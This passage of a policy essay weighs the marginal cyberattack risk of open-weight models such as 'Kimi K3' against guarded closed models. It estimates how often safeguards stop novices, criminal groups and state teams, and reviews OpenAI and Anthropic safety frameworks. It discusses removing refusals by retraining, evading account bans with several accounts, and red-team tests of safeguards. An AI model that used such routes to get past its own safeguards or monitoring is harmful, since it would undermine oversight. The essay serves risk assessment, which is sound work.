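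For an attacker on a fixed budget, the threshold depends on the price of a run. If a run with the open model costs half as much as one with the closed model, the attacker can afford two runs instead of one, and the threshold falls from 86% to about 71%.

### A novice, a criminal group and a state team

The share of runs that safeguards stop depends partly on who is trying to get past them. The table applies the range results to three actors, using invented shares because nobody has measured the real ones.

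| | Novice | Criminal group | Well-funded state team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Public APIs, hosted open models, small models on a laptop | The same, plus stolen accounts and rented machines | Anything on sale, plus its own data centre |
| Main limit | Skill | Money and closed accounts | Secrecy |
| Assumed share of runs that safeguards stop | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Success per run, guarded closed model | 3.5% | 28% | 49% |
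| Success per run, Kimi K3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On these numbers, the open model is the novice's better option. But Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so the novice needs a company to host it, and that company could monitor the work. All the success rates are also too high for a novice, because they come from professional evaluators who gave the model a foothold in the network. For simple jobs, though, 95% is probably too pessimistic. Talos found that people with little skill had easily gotten ordinary cloud models to help them. A novice's baseline may therefore be an ordinary closed model for easy work and a hosted open model for anything the closed model's safeguards usually block.

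The criminal group does better with the closed model on a single run. If the provider bans the group at the first blocked run, one account gives it a 32% chance of success, compared with 65% from ten runs with Kimi K3. Three accounts raise the chance to 68%, assuming the provider doesn't connect them. Whether this group should prefer the open model depends on how hard it is to get a third account, which hacking benchmarks don't measure.

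The state team could get the most out of a frontier API, but it may still use an open model for secrecy, at least for the operation itself. The open model's low success rate matters less for this team, because it can build a copy of its target and test attacks there in private until one works. The team may also have models that nobody else has seen, so the public baseline is only a lower bound on its capability.

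Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced actors who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale. A baseline for the average user would be a poor guide to that harm.

### How the purpose changes the answer

To check whether a test understated a model's capabilities, an evaluator should assume a very capable user and leave b out of the calculation. OpenAI takes this approach in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best available agent frameworks, and trains the model further if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because elicitation keeps improving after the test.

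For a developer about to publish an open model, b can decide the whole question. Suppose the new model would complete the range in 40% of runs. What it adds depends on what people could already get:

| Share of runs that closed models' safeguards stop | Best existing success rate | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% (closed model) | Nothing |
| 50% | 35% (closed model) | 5 percentage points |
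| 90% | 10% (Kimi K3) | 30 percentage points |

OpenAI could leave b out when it compared gpt-oss with o3 on hacking tasks because o3 hardly ever refused them, but nobody could do that today with Astra or Fable 5.1. Developers of open or closed models shouldn't be the ones to estimate b, because both have a stake in the result. Open models look safer if people believe API safeguards are weak, which helps their developers, and more dangerous if people believe the safeguards are strong, which helps developers of closed models.

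A hospital's security team needs the higher of the two rates for the attackers it expects, who are probably the criminal group. Even a rate of 10% per run is high if the attacker can try every hospital in the country. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already encouraged organisations to invest in basic protections and AI-enhanced defences. Most of that work would be the same under either baseline, so the choice mainly affects how urgent it is.

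### Marginal and absolute risk

The 5 or 30 percentage points in the table are marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total, including everything that earlier releases made possible.

Suppose regulators allowed any open model that raised the best available success rate by no more than five percentage points. If that rate started at Kimi K3's 10%, eight releases in a row could each pass, and the public would end up with a model that succeeds half the time. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues ask developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't reach a high or critical level of capability.

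OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it would have little power to intervene after release. That is a good reason to be careful about how much risk a new model adds, but it is at least as good a reason to look at the total risk, including what existing models contribute. An open model's contribution to the baseline can't shrink later, whereas a closed model's can if its provider tightens the safeguards.

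One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that a team could use to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Releases since then would not make a new model look harmless by comparison. The objection is that once one company has released a model far beyond the 2023 level, a competitor's equally capable model also crosses the threshold, even if holding it back would protect nobody.

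### How developers treat what others have released

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another company releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what happened and concluding that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

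The last of these conditions rules out almost nothing when the comparison is with an open-weight model. Once somebody has removed the model's refusals, a private copy has no safeguards, so nearly anything OpenAI kept would be more protective. The decision would then have to rest on the judgement about overall risk, which depends on how much the open model can already do for each kind of attacker. On hacking, at least, OpenAI has instead become stricter, since Astra refuses more than its predecessors did.

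These rules may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current policy, in force since July 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,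 must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

This is a reasonable check on a convenient argument, but it may not apply to hacking. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic can include other threats in its risk reports, but the policy doesn't commit it to including hacking.

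The argument can also become circular. If each company relaxes its commitments because another has, each decision becomes part of the other companies' baseline. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI would still rather a company be honest about what it can do alone than make promises it wouldn't keep.

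Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with the weights it publishes. This is another marginal rule, and its effect depends on what counts as the frontier. If closed models with their safeguards off count, Moonshot could publish a model that completes the range seven times in ten and still meet that aim. If only downloadable models count, publishing a model clearly better than the best of them would violate it.

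### Tests and duties that people have proposed

Evaluators could make an open model as dangerous as an attacker could and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But few other developers have OpenAI's training methods, and the result holds only until somebody finds a better way to elicit the model's capability. Testing this way may also reveal little about hacking, because OpenAI's training barely changed the hacking scores.

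A fair comparison would retrain the older open models too, but Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this. A public institute could apply the same modifications to all the leading open models and share the results with any developer who needs a baseline. The institute would have to guard the modified models, because attackers could use them if they leaked. Scores would still give an incomplete comparison. Wallace and colleagues mention that two models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, which affects who can use them.

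A narrower proposal is that developers try to remove their own model's refusals before release and publish the results. This is cheaper, and it would replace assumptions about new models with evidence. But the attempt would probably succeed, since no defence tested by Brugere and colleagues survived retraining. If failing the test blocks release, the rule comes close to a ban on capable open models. If failing has no consequences, developers can release the model anyway.

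For hacking, the refusal test also measures the wrong thing. As released, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, so a developer could make its refusals very hard to remove without making it less useful as a hacking agent. A better test would require the developer to run the altered copy as an agent and report how much it could do. The decision to release could then depend on capability, and refusals would count only if they lowered it, and only by that amount. The organisations that signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions might object that a capability limit also keeps models from defenders, which is a reasonable concern for investigations like Hugging Face's.

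Duties on hosting services would apply after a model's release. In the calculation, customer checks and monitoring would also give a hosted open model a b above zero. These measures would hinder the novice most and have little effect on the state team.

Attackers can avoid the duties by moving to a host in a country without such a law, or to a smaller model on their own machine. Either option is less reliable or takes more skill, so the duties could still help, though less as smaller models improve. Security testers would also lose some privacy, and identity checks could exclude students and independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. A host could reduce this problem by asking for more proof only when a customer wants large amounts of computing or sends requests that look like a live attack.

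AISI thinks no current approach guarantees safety, but that several combined could meaningfully reduce the risk. The proposals here complement each other, because worst-case tests would show how dangerous a model is and duties on hosts would limit who can easily run it.

### The missing experiment

Settling the dispute requires a single experiment that compares open and closed models on the same tasks with the same budget. It would test an open model as released, a copy of it with refusals removed, a closed model with its safeguards off, and the same closed model as customers get it. Testing another copy of the open model, with a random edit about as large as the one that removes refusals, would show whether editing alone changes the agent's results.

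| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Open model as released and its refusal-removed copy | How much refusals held the agent back |
| Refusal-removed copy and randomly edited copy | How much of the change comes from editing as such |
| Refusal-removed copy and closed model with safeguards off | The gap in capability |
| Closed model with safeguards off and as sold | The share of capability that safeguards withhold |
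| Refusal-removed copy and closed model as sold | Which one sets the baseline for these users |

AISI or CAISI would be the natural choice to run it. Both already test closed models with the safeguards off and have isolated ranges where an agent can't harm anyone. Either would need the provider's written permission to test its safeguards. The provider's monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers, or they might watch those accounts more closely than a real attacker's.

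The testers should include people with little security experience as well as experts, since a single value of b can't describe both. They should record how many runs each person completed before the provider closed the account, and how long that person then took to resume. At least one range should have active defenders, so that failed attempts have consequences.

The choice of framework could distort the result, as it probably did with David and Gervais's stock Gemma. Assessors should therefore test each model in both a common framework and one that suits it, and put equal effort into adapting a framework to each model. A set of ordinary programming tasks would show whether a model was failing because of the framework or because of the hacking itself.

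The main expense would be the skilled people trying to get past the safeguards, because they have to be there for every run. Computing would cost far less. At the prices AISI used, 100 range runs would cost about $8,500 with Opus 4.6 and $4,600 with GLM-5.2, though newer models may cost more. An institute could begin with fewer guarded runs and add more only if the results were near the threshold.

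For a risk assessment, the institute would need to publish only the share of capability that each group recovered, and it could keep the methods private. Attackers could still use those figures to choose a provider, so the provider should have time to repair its safeguards before publication. The repaired system would then need another test, because the earlier figure would be out of date.
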